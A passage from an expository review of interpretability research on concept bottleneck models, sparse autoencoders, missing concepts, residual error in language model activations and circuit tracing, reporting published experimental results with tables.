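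Verghese and colleagues therefore added a second loss to penalise any single correction that makes the answer worse. The largest increase fell to 0.0004 and the share of orders with some harm fell to 51.4%. Accuracy before corrections stayed at about 78% under all three kinds of training.

Correcting all the listed attributes tended to do more harm when the set was more incomplete, and so did correcting only some of them. The association was modest, and because every set had 50 attributes, the more incomplete sets also contained less informative attributes. In simulations with five listed concepts, giving the hidden concepts more influence on the answer increased the harm from correcting all five, but not the largest harm from partial corrections.

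### A gap that training never covered

In the bird experiments, models could learn to work around missing attributes because those attributes were visible in the training photographs. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, tested what happens when some of the features missing from the concept list appear only after training. They generated pictures of two types of fictional robot that differ in features such as foot shape. The feet came in ten varieties, some pointed and some flat. The training pictures showed only six varieties, each with its own entry in the concept list, while 40% of the test robots had one of the other four.

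All the foot concepts are false for these robots, so the list doesn't show whether their feet are pointed or flat. After the researchers corrected every listed concept, a standard bottleneck model classified 77% of these robots correctly and 92% of the others. When the list contained the concepts that determined the type, the figures were 91% and 93%.

Three other designs pass some image information around the concept scores, but even after perfect corrections, none did better than an ordinary network, which reached 88%. The concept embedding model did encode the shape of the unfamiliar feet. A classifier trained on its vectors for those robots recovered the shape with 99% accuracy. But classifiers trained on the familiar robots were only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones, so the model's head, which had also learned from familiar robots, could make little use of the information.

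The same study tested for leakage. When a language model chose the concept list, correcting every concept lowered the standard model's accuracy from 73% to 64%. The researchers then rounded the standard model's own concept scores to yes or no. This changed none of its yes-or-no predictions about the concepts, but accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the model had been relying on information in the unrounded scores.

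### Adding an unnamed channel

Designers can add a separate part to the model for information the named concepts miss, to keep it from distorting the named scores. Hybrid models add unnamed units that feed into the head alongside the concepts. Hybrid post-hoc models make a second prediction from the original image representation and add it to the concept-based one. Designers call these additions *residual channels*. Unlike the residual in unmixing, a residual channel is a learned input to the decision, and a large value in it doesn't necessarily mean that anything is new.

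A drawback of simple residual channels is that they stay the same when a user corrects a concept, which is what misled the head in the newt example. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, let corrections change the channel too. For each input, their model estimates how uncertain every concept and unnamed unit is, and how their errors vary together. If a user raises one concept's internal score by Δ, the expected value of an unnamed unit changes by

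Δ × (covariance of the unit and the concept) / (variance of the concept).

For instance, with a covariance of −2 and a variance of 4, raising the concept's score by 3 lowers the unit by 1.5. In principle this could fix the newt example, because a negative covariance would switch the unit from "agree" to "disagree". According to the paper, however, the estimated covariance may be too weak for corrections to change the channel much.

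They tested the model on the bird photographs and on photographs of 50 kinds of animal, with complete and incomplete concept sets. These are the accuracies before any corrections:

| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 | Animals, 85 | Animals, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bottleneck | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Stochastic bottleneck, no channel | 71.3% | 49.0% | 91.9% | 68.4% |
| Stochastic bottleneck, 20 unnamed units | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |
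| Ordinary network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |

The channel adds almost nothing to accuracy when the concept set is complete, but 19 to 23 points when it is incomplete. On the animal photographs, the model with the channel is right 91.8% of the time, and the linear classifier with perfect values for the nine concepts is right 76.2% of the time. So for at least 15.6% of the photographs, the model is right where the classifier is wrong. This is a lower limit on the share of decisions that depend on the channel, and the true share could be much larger. Someone who sees only "stripes" and "paws" for a particular photograph can't tell whether those concepts decided the answer.

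The number of unnamed units also matters. When Marcou and colleagues increased it from 20 to 500 and trained without the endpoint loss, correcting the bird attributes hardly changed the accuracy. The concept scores were about as good as before, so the model's list of attributes could look convincing but have little influence on its answer. With the endpoint loss, corrections had a strong effect at both sizes.

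A strong response to corrections shows that the concepts can change an answer, but not how much they contributed to it before the correction. Many users might accept unnamed units that determine one answer in six in exchange for a gain of 23 points, but probably not units that determine nearly every answer. Researchers could measure these contributions directly because the head in these models is linear. Each answer's score is the sum of contributions from the named concepts and the unnamed units, plus a constant, much like the split in Steerling-8B. Researchers could also fix the unnamed units at their average values and count how many answers change.

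## Learned dictionaries with too few entries, tested on synthetic data

A concept bottleneck model can encode a missing concept in the scores of the listed ones. Similarly, if a sparse autoencoder, which learns its dictionary from activations, has too few latents, its dictionary entries can include parts of the features it leaves out.

### How training sets the atoms

For an activation x, the encoder computes the coefficients w and the decoder uses them to rebuild the activation:

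w = σ(E(x − b) + c),

x̂ = Dw + b.

D again holds the atoms, and E has one row for each latent. The *decoder bias* b is a constant vector added to every reconstruction, and c sets how strong a match must be before a latent becomes active. The function σ replaces negative values with zero, and in some designs it also keeps only the largest coefficients.

Training starts from random values and works through millions of activations in small batches. After each batch, it changes E, D, b and c slightly to lower the sparse coding objective from earlier, the squared reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty. Unlike before, D can change too. Designs that keep only the largest coefficients don't need the penalty.

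After training, researchers freeze all the parameters, because the names they give the latents would soon be out of date if the atoms kept changing. A new input then changes only the coefficients, so any distortion the atoms acquired in training affects every later explanation.

Synthetic data let researchers check learned atoms against the true features, which are unknown in a language model. The experimenter chooses a direction for each feature, decides which features each sample contains and adds up their directions. The experimenter can then measure the angle between a learned atom and the feature it should represent.

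### One latent for two features

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) started with the smallest possible case, an autoencoder with a single latent and two perpendicular features of length one, A and B. They varied only how often the features occurred together.

| Relation between A and B | B's frequency when A is present | B's frequency when A is absent | What the latent learned |
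|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | A alone |
| B occurs only with A | 20% | 0% | A plus about a quarter as much B |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | A plus some B, if the penalty is weak |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | A minus some B |

Minimizing squared error explains the pattern. If the latent responds only to A, the best reconstruction includes the average amount of B. The bias supplies B's average for samples without A, and the atom adds the difference between that and B's average for samples with A. If the features are independent, the two averages are equal, so the atom contains only A and the bias contains 0.2 of B, as the experiment found. In the other three cases the difference is 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. The measured blend in the second case was slightly larger than 0.2, probably because the encoder also learned to respond to B.

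The second case is a hierarchy, such as "dog" and "poodle". A dictionary with room for only one of them would learn a "dog" atom that includes some of the "poodle" concept, so its reconstruction of every dog would include a little of that concept too.

A stronger sparsity penalty helped only with positive correlation. In that case, a blended latent also activates when B occurs alone, and the penalty raises the loss for those extra activations. In a hierarchy B never occurs alone, and a negative share of B doesn't make the latent activate more often, so there are no extra activations to penalize.

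To find the cause, Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for every blend from pure A to pure B. They used an autoencoder whose encoder and decoder share the same direction. In one test, 30% of samples contained A alone and 10% contained both features. Leaving out the bias and the penalty, an atom tilted from A towards B by an angle φ has an average squared error of

0.3 sin²φ + 0.1(1 − sin 2φ).

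The pure atom has an error of 0.100. The minimum is 0.070, at a tilt of about 17 degrees. If the two frequencies are swapped, so that A usually comes with B, the best tilt is about 40 degrees, close to an equal blend, and tilting reduces the error from 0.300 to 0.046. Some tilt always lowers the total error because, for a small tilt φ, the extra error on samples with A alone grows with φ², while the reduction on samples with both features grows with φ. Adding a sparsity penalty to the loss did not move the minimum in either test.

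### Enough latents for every feature

As a control, Chanin and colleagues repeated the two correlated cases with two latents. The latents recovered both features correctly, even with the weak penalty that had allowed blending before. So the blending in those cases came from having too few latents, not from correlation alone. In the hierarchical case, a second latent would instead have caused the fault described earlier for "starts with S" and "short", where a specific latent represents part of what a general one should.

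With more features, an autoencoder can have enough latents and still fail to recover the features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents, with the correct average number active. When all features were equally common, three of four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine above 0.8.

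The fourth design, TopK, keeps a fixed number of latents active for every input. It recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data contained enough information. When some features were much rarer than others, as they probably are in language, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%. All four found mainly the most common features. This suggests that rare concepts are the most likely to lack an atom, much as rare words are the most likely to be missing from a vocabulary chosen by word frequency.

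### Signs of blending in language models

The features of Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, are not known, so Chanin and colleagues looked for blending indirectly. If existing latents contain parts of missing features, they should lose those parts when the missing features get latents of their own. The researchers trained autoencoders on the model's activations, using 250 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They then made two copies of each autoencoder, added 64 latents to one copy and trained both on another 250 million tokens.

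They compared the original atoms in the two copies and measured how much of the difference lay in the span of the 64 new atoms. They then subtracted the amount that lay in the span of 64 random vectors. The result was positive at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, and much larger at widths of 4,096 or less.

In one case, a single latent added to a dictionary of 8,192 came to respond to stylesheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost most of the stylesheet direction responded to "rel", an attribute that pages use to link stylesheets and other files. This is consistent with a general latent losing a more specific feature to the new one.

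Random vectors are a fairly weak control, though. A language model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and both the new atoms and any drift in the old ones probably lean towards those directions, so some overlap could appear without blending. A stricter control would replace the random vectors with atoms from a separate training run.

### Too few active latents

A dictionary can be large enough and still have too few latents active at once. Researchers call the average number of active latents *L0*, and they usually treat it as a free parameter that sets the tradeoff between short descriptions and accurate ones.

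In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested that view with 50 perpendicular, correlated features, of which an average of 11 were active. Every autoencoder had 50 latents. With L0 set to 11, training recovered the features exactly. With L0 at 18, some atoms were blends of features but many were correct, and with L0 at 5, every atom was a blend.

They then built an autoencoder by hand from the true features and also limited it to five active latents. Its mean squared error was 4.88, 79% higher than the 2.73 of the trained autoencoder with its blended atoms. Training rewards lower error, so under this limit it favors the blended atoms over the correct dictionary.

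The reason is much the same as in the single-latent case. Suppose A and B are both present, but the limit allows only A's latent to be active. Tilting A's atom slightly towards B recovers a little of B and adds almost no other error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that if the limit ever excludes a feature that is present, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. Their proof leaves out the bias and assumes perpendicular features. It predicts blending whenever features occur together, but uncorrelated features did not blend in their experiments, presumably because the bias absorbed the average.

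In a small experiment with five features, an average of two of them active, the researchers started the autoencoder at the correct answer and set L0 to 1.8. Training still moved it away, and four atoms picked up a share of the fifth feature, positive or negative according to the correlation. In the 50-feature data, raising L0 from 2 to the correct 11 during training left many atoms wrong, while lowering it from 20 to 11 gave the right features.

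The two shortages also interact. With only 25 latents for the 50 features, the best L0 was about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features were active on average. Even at that setting, the atoms contained parts of the other 25 features.

### Choosing a dictionary by its error

Researchers often compare autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the one with the lowest curve. In these experiments, researchers following this rule would reject the true dictionary at every L0 below 11. This threshold can't be read from the plot, and nobody knows it for a language model.

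Largely random atoms can also give a good fit. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2b while keeping parts of them at or near random values. One such autoencoder explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for a fully trained one. On vectors that summarise satellite observations, *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 78% for the best 16 of 1,024 random atoms. Learned atoms explained 97%, a clear improvement. A fit of 78% would look respectable on its own, so it is more useful to compare learned atoms with a random baseline.

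Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest another measure, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of atoms. Atoms that have absorbed the same extra feature resemble each other more, so this average should rise when atoms mix features. In the synthetic data, it was lowest at the correct L0. In two small models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Small groups of latents also classified text by known concepts best at roughly that L0. Most publicly available autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

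The measure is better at detecting a setting that is far too low than at finding the right one, because its curve can be nearly flat over a wide range. It would also give a worse score to a correct dictionary if the model's own features resembled each other. But if the estimate of 200 active latents is even roughly right, it conflicts with the preference, cited by Bhalla and colleagues, for explanations of fewer than 32 concepts. A possible compromise is to train with 200 active latents and show readers only the largest coefficients. The list would be incomplete, but its atoms would probably be purer.

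### Matching latents to 16,384 features

Most synthetic tests are much smaller than a language model. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger standard test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. On average, 34 features are active at once, and some are hundreds of times as common as others. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature requires its parent and excludes its siblings, as "poodle" requires "dog" and excludes "beagle". The recommended autoencoder has 4,096 latents, so at least three quarters of the features cannot have their own latent.

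The benchmark scores the atoms and the activity of the latents separately:

1. It computes the absolute cosine between every atom and every true feature.
2. It pairs each atom with a different feature so that the total cosine is as high as possible. The average over the pairs is the atom score, which the paper calls MCC.
3. It also treats each latent as a detector for the feature closest to its atom. *Precision* is the share of the latent's activations in which that feature is really present, and *recall* is the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent catches. The F1 score combines the two, and 1 is perfect.

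The Matryoshka autoencoder did best in the original tests, with an F1 of about 0.88. It requires the first 128, the first 512 and the first 2,048 latents each to reconstruct the activation on their own, as well as together with the rest. Linear classifiers trained on the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained enough information to detect those features more accurately than the autoencoder did.

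Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed the activations relatively poorly. A design based on matching pursuit, which adds one latent at a time according to its overlap with the residual, reconstructed them best but recovered the features poorly. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, its reconstructions improved while its atoms and detections got worse. It was fitting the activations using accidental overlaps between features, much as a large spectral library can fit a pixel with minerals that aren't there.

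Detection has since improved quickly. In *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes* (2026), one of the benchmark's creators describes asking Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, to work on new designs. Within about two days, Claude had raised the best F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, matching the supervised classifiers. The atom score rose less, from 0.78 to 0.84.

A further check, in which the creator supplied the true feature activations and trained only the 4,096 atoms, suggests why. Even then the atom score was about 0.87, a cosine equivalent to an angle of about 30 degrees. That is not much less than the 37 degrees between damp soil and its library spectrum in the earlier example. A latent can therefore be active at almost exactly the right times while its atom points well away from the true feature's direction. This matters little for detecting a concept, but it matters more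 when someone adds the atom to a model's activation to change its behaviour, because doing so would add other features too.

### Wrong coefficients and wrong atoms

The omitted-variable formula can describe both kinds of dictionary. Let each column of X be one activation, and write X = DW + MA. Here D and W contain the listed features and their true coefficients, and M and A contain the missing features and their strengths. For simplicity, let D include the bias as an extra atom whose coefficient is always one. If the atoms are fixed and correct, least squares produces the false weights derived earlier. If the coefficients are fixed and correct instead, the same regression applies to the atoms and gives

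D̂ = D + M·AWᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹.

This reproduces the shares of 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 in the single-latent experiment. The two errors differ in ways that matter to users:

| | Fixed vocabulary | Dictionary during training |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | The coefficients | The atoms, and through them later coefficients |
| What the error depends on | How similar the missing feature's direction is to the atoms | How often the missing feature occurs with the listed ones |
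| Which inputs it affects | Those that contain the missing feature | All those that activate a distorted latent |
| Repair | Add the missing atom and fit again | Add latents and retrain |

A missing feature perpendicular to every atom can distort a learned atom, as B distorted A, even though it does no harm to a fixed vocabulary. The atoms in a fixed vocabulary can be poor from the start, as CLIP's word vectors may be, but a missing concept does not make them worse. Real training adjusts atoms and coefficients together, so a learned dictionary can have errors in both.

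Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested whether a trained autoencoder's atoms or its encoder does more to limit the recovery of features. They kept the atoms but replaced the encoder with FISTA, an algorithm that solves the sparse coding problem afresh for each input. This hardly improved recovery. With the true atoms, FISTA recovered the features almost perfectly at every size from 50 to 10,000 features, so the learned atoms were the main problem in these tests.

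But learning better atoms is difficult. An older technique that alternates between solving for coefficients and updating atoms worked well with up to about 500 features, but its recovery score fell to about 0.3 out of 1 with 10,000. However, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) cites an experiment on Pythia-160M, a small language model, in which calculating the coefficients more carefully did improve the results.

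### What synthetic features leave out

In all these data sets, each feature is a single direction and features combine by addition, but some concepts in language models seem to form circles or other shapes. The correlations and hierarchies are also much simpler than those of language, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they correlate. Synthetic features have no meaning, so the tests can't show whether people would name a blended latent correctly.

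Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a method that fails under these ideal assumptions is unlikely to work on a real model. Their argument is reasonable for the assumption that features add up. But they chose other properties, such as the crowding of features, to make the test hard, and a real model could be easier in those respects. Success on synthetic data doesn't reliably carry over to real models either. The creator of the improved autoencoder suspects that some of the gains are specific to this data set. On language models, one of the main changes to the autoencoder seemed to fail at its original setting, and at weaker settings its effect was hard to tell from noise.

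## The unexplained part of language model activations

In a real language model, researchers can't score learned atoms against the true features, but they can measure what an autoencoder leaves out. For each token, the residual is the model's activation at one layer minus the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. Remote-sensing researchers search similar residuals for unlisted materials. A language model's residual also seems to contain some of the concepts missing from the autoencoder's dictionary, but a large part of it is probably something else.

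### What losing the residual costs

Variance explained, the usual measure of fit, counts every direction of the activation equally, although the model may depend on some directions far more than others. Researchers therefore also test the reconstruction inside the model. They record the model's cross-entropy on some text, replace the activation at one layer with the reconstruction, and run the later layers. The rise in cross-entropy measures how much worse the model predicts the text without the residual.

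The usual way of reporting this test makes the dictionary look more accurate than it is. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained an autoencoder on the activations of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. On conversations like those in its training data, the autoencoder explained 81% of the variance and recovered 96% of the loss. But the 96% is relative to setting the whole activation to zero, which raises the cross-entropy by about 10 and leaves the model almost useless. Replacing the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction still raised cross-entropy by 0.39, so the typical probability the model gave the right next token fell by about a third.

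Early work found that replacing activations with their reconstructions hurt predictions more than random changes of the same length, which suggested that residuals matter more than their size implies. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports that this difference disappeared when later researchers pointed the random change along the difference between two real activations. So the early comparison may only have shown that models are more sensitive to changes in the directions they normally use.

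### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues asked how much of the residual can be predicted from the activation. They collected about 247,000 activations from two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B and ran publicly available autoencoders on them. They then fitted a single matrix B on 150,000 of the activations, so that Bx approximates the residual for each activation x, and tested it on the rest.

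Depending on the autoencoder, the matrix predicted 15% to 72% of the residual's variance, which the authors summarise as about half. A similar linear fit predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in the residual's squared length. Much of the error is therefore systematic. The tokens that a small autoencoder rebuilds badly are mostly ones that a larger autoencoder also rebuilds badly.

B did more than correct for shrinkage in the reconstructions, which were about 10% shorter than the activations. If it had only corrected for shrinkage, the predicted residual would point the same way as the activation, with a cosine near 1, but the actual cosine was about 0.5.

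The earlier algebra suggests why some of the residual is predictable. If the set S of selected atoms were fixed, the least-squares residual would be (I − P_S)x, a fixed matrix times the activation, and a linear fit would predict it perfectly. In practice the selected atoms change from token to token, and so does the matrix. A missing feature perpendicular to every atom stays entirely in the residual whichever atoms are selected, so a single matrix can largely pick it out. If the feature overlaps with the atoms, the part left in the residual depends on which atoms are active, so it is harder to predict linearly.

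Engels and colleagues call the predictable part, Bx, the *linear error* and the rest the *nonlinear error*. They argue that the nonlinear error contains fewer not-yet-learned features than the linear error, and several results support this claim.

In the middle layers, with the number of active latents held fixed, linear error shrank as dictionaries grew, while nonlinear error stayed roughly constant across several orders of magnitude of dictionary size. The features that larger dictionaries gained must therefore have come mostly from the linear part of the error. In other layers, nonlinear error fell slightly as dictionaries grew.

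Another test used squared length. If a vector is a sum of nearly perpendicular features from the activation, the vector's squared length should be linearly predictable from the activation. This prediction was almost perfect for the activation itself. Across 329 autoencoders, it was notably less accurate for the nonlinear error than for the linear error.

Finally, they took one autoencoder whose two kinds of error were about equal in size and trained a new autoencoder on each. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, and the other left 54%. Its latents were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable than the other's. Interpretability was measured by whether a language model could use a written description of a latent to predict where it activates.

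These last differences are small. An autoencoder that leaves 54% unexplained hasn't turned the linear error into a clear list of concepts either. Because the linear error is a matrix times the whole activation, it can also include underestimates of features already in the dictionary. And by the argument about overlapping atoms, the nonlinear part could contain some missing features too, though the evidence suggests it contains fewer.

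Leaving out the nonlinear error makes the model's predictions worse. When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. Poorly chosen coefficients explain little of the nonlinear error. Replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best coefficients reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

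If researchers grouped these residuals and named each group, as the remote-sensing studies did, some names would probably describe distortions of listed concepts. Others might describe structure that is not a sum of directions.

### Dictionaries for rare subjects

Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing, and enlarging the dictionary is an inefficient way to capture them. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) cites work at Anthropic that found latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods but none for its coffee shops or street intersections. The Anthropic work suggested that a dictionary may need a billion latents to capture a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

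Muhamed and colleagues specialised an existing dictionary instead. For physics, they used a search system to find 13.9 million tokens of web text related to a 9,200-token sample, then continued training a general autoencoder with 16,384 latents on that text. On physics papers, the specialised autoencoder preserved the model's predictions better than one trained further on general web text, with the same number of active latents. More of the papers' rare words were also among the ten words most strongly promoted by at least one of its latents. This is a rough measure of coverage, because a latent can promote a word without representing the concept behind it.

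They also tested whether the new latents were useful. They took a classifier that had learned to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, and deleted the latents that encoded gender. With the specialised autoencoder, accuracy on the group classified least accurately rose by 12.5%. They used balanced, labelled examples to choose which latents to delete, so the method might work less well without such labels.

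However, continued training changes the old atoms and can make them worse at representing other text. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) found that training a general autoencoder further on United Nations debates raised the variance it explained on debates from 69% to 85%, but lowered the variance it explained on general text from 72% to 52%.

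One method keeps an existing autoencoder unchanged and trains a second one, with 1,024 latents, to predict the first one's reconstruction error on text from a single subject. The second autoencoder takes the full activation as input, and about five of its latents are active at a time. The final reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a more general chain, in which each new autoencoder takes the previous one's reconstruction error as input and learns to reconstruct it.

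On Qwen-2.5-7B, the second dictionary had these effects:

| Text | Variance explained, before | After | Cross-entropy with the reconstruction, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% | 4.72 | 2.06 |
| UN debates | 69.3% | 77.4% | 2.46 | 2.28 |

Results on general text changed by less than 1%. On Russian text, the typical probability of the right next token rose about 14-fold, but the first dictionary was trained on educational web pages in English. With a publicly available dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, which already fitted Russian much better, cross-entropy on Russian fell only from 2.54 to 2.41.

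Training on the residual may not be the important step. Koriagin and colleagues also added 1,024 randomly initialised latents directly to the old dictionary and trained only those. This too explained 77.4% of the variance on UN debates, with slightly more latents active. The result is unsurprising because, with the old latents fixed, the new ones can reduce the error only by fitting what the old ones leave unexplained.

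In both versions, the old latents keep their old coefficients, so any false weight stays in the description, and these measurements can't detect it. In the earlier moss example, a second dictionary trained on the residuals would learn the spectrum of sand, and the description would become soil, grass and sand. Getting the correct description, soil and moss, would require adding an atom for the whole moss spectrum and refitting all the coefficients together.

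### The text a dictionary learns from

The Russian result suggests that a dictionary's gaps depend on its training text. Kissane and colleagues tested this with the *refusal direction*, which earlier researchers had shown influences whether a model refuses. They found it by taking the difference between the chat model's average activations at the end of harmful requests and at the end of harmless ones.

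Researchers trained two autoencoders on the same layer of the same model, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million tokens of training data. One used the Pile, a large collection that includes web text, and the other used conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers rebuilt the refusal direction from each dictionary's most relevant atoms, with refitted weights. They needed more than 32 atoms from the Pile dictionary to rebuild the direction more accurately than a single atom from the chat dictionary did.

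Such a gap was hard to see in the overall scores. On conversations, the Pile dictionary explained 75% of the variance and the chat dictionary explained 81%. An average over all activations can hide the near-absence of one concept, much as a pixel's root-mean-square error can hide one narrow absorption feature.

The Pile latents that differed most between harmful and harmless requests also looked like stand-ins. One was active mostly at the end of a chatbot's answer, and another on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. A third, the closest to the refusal direction, seemed to respond to mentions of harm in general. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are much rarer in the Pile than other harmful text, so a latent for them would add little to a limited dictionary.

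The autoencoder's training text mattered more than the version of the model. An autoencoder trained on the base model's activations from conversations reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations from the Pile.

This is unusually direct evidence about a missing concept, but it covers one direction in one small model, with one training run for each combination of model and text. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports a case in which changing only the random starting point left just 30% of the features in common. Several runs per text would show how much of the gap is due to chance, though chance seems unlikely to explain all of a 32-to-one ratio.

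### Residuals as nodes in an explanation

The methods so far measure or reduce the residual. *Circuit tracing*, an attempt to explain how a model gets from a prompt to its next word, includes the residual in the explanation.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace the model's feedforward layers with *transcoders*. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing the input. In their cross-layer version, a latent reads the model's state at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million latents and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million latents and an error of 21.7%.

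Errors build up across layers. With transcoders in every layer, the 18-layer model's most likely next token matched the original's on only half the test prompts. The researchers excluded easy prompts, where the original gave its top token a probability above 80%, so the match rate on ordinary text would presumably be higher.

To study a particular prompt, researchers add back the residual, the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, at every layer and token. The output then exactly matches the original model's. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same technique, notes that the match holds only for that prompt, because the residuals are computed from it. In the resulting graph, each residual appears as an *error node*. An error node influences later nodes but has no inputs of its own, so a path traced back from the answer ends when it reaches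 one.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure the effect of error nodes. *Completeness* is roughly the share of direct inputs to the important nodes that don't come from error nodes. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the answer that starts at the words of the prompt, when traced back through the whole graph. In one representative graph, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61, so 39% of the influence on the answer began at error nodes. With separate transcoders for each layer, completeness was almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37.

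The gap arises because a longer path is more likely to pass through an error node. If each step back keeps 80% of the influence, two steps keep 64% and three keep 51%. For another prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with separate ones. Raising each completeness score to the power of the corresponding path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the actual replacement scores. This is only a rough check because the figures come from different prompts.

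Deleting nodes to make a graph readable increases the unexplained share, because deleted nodes count as errors in the scores. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, while the standard version with 55 nodes had 0.70.

The unexplained part can be much larger when the input is unfamiliar. When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a harmful request disguised by scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The model refused, but they couldn't trace why. In a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say that error nodes often prevent them from tracing the important circuits.

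The review also reports that making the replacement model more accurate does not always raise its replacement score. Further training of transcoders for GPT-2, an older language model, reduced a standard measure of the difference between the replacement model's predictions and the original's from 0.33 to 0.20. The replacement score nevertheless fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the model's own neurons. A feedforward layer's output is an exact weighted sum of its neurons' activity, so the neurons leave no remainder. In a test of subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the behaviour, and circuits of neurons were as small as circuits of autoencoder latents.

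That is a strong result for a simple grammatical task, but researchers still have to label the neurons, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues found neurons substantially less interpretable than transcoder latents for a given level of accuracy. Using neurons removes the error nodes, but it may move some of the uncertainty into the labels.

### Finding concepts and testing for them

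A dictionary with gaps can still be useful for some purposes. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are better at discovering concepts nobody had specified than at detecting or controlling concepts people already have in mind.

They argue that the results on detection are poor because a reconstruction contains less information than the activation it came from. Anyone who can already label examples of a concept can train a classifier on the activation itself, which still includes whatever the dictionary left in the residual. One large evaluation they review covered 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on latents did not beat classifiers trained on activations, even when examples were scarce or some labels were wrong. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* reports a similar result for predicting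 whether a question can be answered. Classifiers trained on activations did better within each type of question, and those trained on latents transferred inconsistently to other types.

Unreliable latents are less of a problem for discovery because people can check what they find. Suppose an autoencoder latent leads researchers to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks. They can label the headlines for protests directly and test the idea without using the latent again, which will expose the error if the latent was unreliable. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that results on known concepts are improving, and that some researchers consider detection and control more important than discovery.

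Direct labelling guards well against false discoveries but doesn't reveal concepts the dictionary lacks. It can also confirm a concept that only correlates with the missing one. Suppose surprise is what attracts readers, the dictionary has no latent for surprise, and surprising headlines are often phrased as questions. The autoencoder would suggest "questions", and direct labelling would confirm that questions get more clicks. But rewriting headlines as questions wouldn't attract more readers unless it also made them more surprising. Because a dictionary can omit concepts the model uses, failing to find a latent for a concept is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

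### The dictionaries of 2026

Recent releases have made dictionaries available for many more models and layers. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes dictionaries trained for three Qwen3 chat models and lists Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope as similar collections. These millions of features are spread across dozens of layers and three positions within each layer. For Qwen3-1.7B, the model the paper analyses most closely, each dictionary has about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

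The larger dictionaries were not consistently better. On the outputs of the attention layers, which move information between tokens, the dictionaries with 65,000 latents preserved the model's predictions less reliably than those with 16,000. He et al. suggest that the extra latents split or absorbed broader features that had been stable. In one early layer, the larger dictionary also explained unusually little of the variance.

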